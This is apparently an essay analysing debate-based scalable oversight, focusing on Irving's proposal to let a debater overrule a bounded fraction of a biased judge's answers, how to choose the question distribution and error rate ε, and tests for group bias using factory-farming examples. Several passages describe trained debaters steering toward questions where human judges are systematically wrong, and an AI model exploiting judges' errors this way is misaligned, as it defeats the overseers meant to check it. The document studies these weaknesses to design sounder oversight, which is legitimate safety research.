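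Scoring by the change in judges' confidence works better for training debaters than for labelling answers. It measures who argued well, so a debater who raised the judges' confidence that slavery was acceptable from 1% to 3% would win, but nobody should train a model to give that answer. If the developer already assigns sides at random, scoring the change mainly reduces noise in the reward, because a good argument for an unpopular side no longer counts as a loss.

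### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Splitting and rescoring both leave a biased weight in place. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests designing the debate so that its result is safe even if the judge makes systematic errors that nobody can locate. He models the human as an oracle *H*, a black box that takes a question *x* and returns an answer, and assumes that

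Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε, when *x* is drawn from μ

Here the distribution μ specifies how likely each question is to come up, and ε is the largest share of wrong answers. In a moral debate, a "wrong" answer could mean one that the judge would not have given if the conclusion had not mattered to his group.

One debater tries to prove a claim and the other tries to stop her. The opponent may mark a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the claim wins only if its support survives every such set of changes.

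Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule 10 answers. Alice claims that animals suffer badly on most of 31 farms, and the judges agree with her about 26 of them. Bob can reverse 10 of those answers, but Alice still wins because 16 is a majority. If the judges had agreed with her about only 25, she would have lost. Her six-step case for a ban fails because Bob needs to overrule only claim 5. To defend the ban, she would need grounds that do not all depend on the same few judgements.

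*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a similar condition for a system with one AI and no opponent, and argues that any result based on human judgement should survive a few mistakes. It suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote corrects careless slips, but not errors that most of the people share.

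Irving's rule can correct shared errors in only one direction. Suppose Bob has to prove that factory farming should stay legal, and the ranchers accept one of his premises out of loyalty. Alice can overrule that answer, even if nobody knew in advance that it was biased. But if Alice has to prove that factory farming should be banned and the ranchers wrongly reject her premise, she has no way to restore it. If the developer ran the debate both ways, she might find that neither side can prove its case. She would then have no verdict on the most divisive questions, as with a strict bridging threshold.

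### Which questions to count

The rule also depends on μ, which Irving leaves open. It could be the natural distribution of questions people normally face, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. He warns that the two may be very different, and that debaters could concentrate on an odd set of questions where people are often wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a reason to expect this, arguing that optimisation pressure leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

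Suppose loyalty misleads ranchers on 1% of the questions people normally face, all of them about animals, but 60% of the questions in debates about meat come from that 1%. If the developer uses the natural distribution and sets ε at 1%, the assumption about errors holds, but an opponent can overrule the ranchers' answers to all of those questions, which makes it very hard to prove anything about animals. If she uses the induced distribution with the same ε, the opponent can overrule only 1% of the answers in the debate, while ranchers may be wrong about 60% of them, so the rule would no longer protect her.

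In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai makes a similar point with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will ever stop running. If the debate is about one program, the opponent can overrule every answer relevant to it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objects that human errors have too much structure to describe with a single number. Tiredness produces mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a predictable direction. Identity can also produce predictable mistakes, since a debater who knows that the judge is a rancher can guess which way he will err.

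The list of marked questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving therefore proposes making a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question is known. Whenever the debate consults the judge, Cliff decides whether to reject the answer, starting afresh each time so that he cannot adapt. The developer checks that Cliff stays within his limit on rejections by drawing sample questions from μ and counting how many he would reject. Irving acknowledges that Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance.

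### Setting ε without an answer key

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε for Irving's rule when many of the questions have no answer key. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a similar problem. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out a check incorrectly, and both numbers have to be supplied for each application.

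Irving replied that people can sometimes give more accurate answers with more time, more expertise and a larger team. If the developer also knows μ, she can compare these answers with the ordinary ones to get some idea of ε. This is reasonable for a question about the distress of sows, where a team of vets could spend a month on the evidence. On claim 5, a larger team of ranchers might become more confident without becoming more accurate. Adding vegans would probably change the answer, but the developer would have no independent way to tell whether the new answer was more accurate.

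A swap test, which asks the same question twice and changes only the group involved, could reveal some errors. Suppose a panel answers 1,000 such pairs, everyone agrees that the group is irrelevant, and the answers differ in 30 pairs. At least one answer in each of those 30 pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 2,000 answers, or 1.5%, are wrong. But Irving's rule needs an upper limit on errors, and the test gives only a lower limit because it misses cases where the panel gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

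Irving's other suggestion was to set ε by what the system can still do. The developer would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way. Somebody can at least see whether research has stalled, but with moral questions the developer would have to decide which conclusions a working system ought to be able to reach. If she lowered ε because the system could no longer prove that factory farming is wrong, or that it is permissible, she would be setting the limit by her own opinion.
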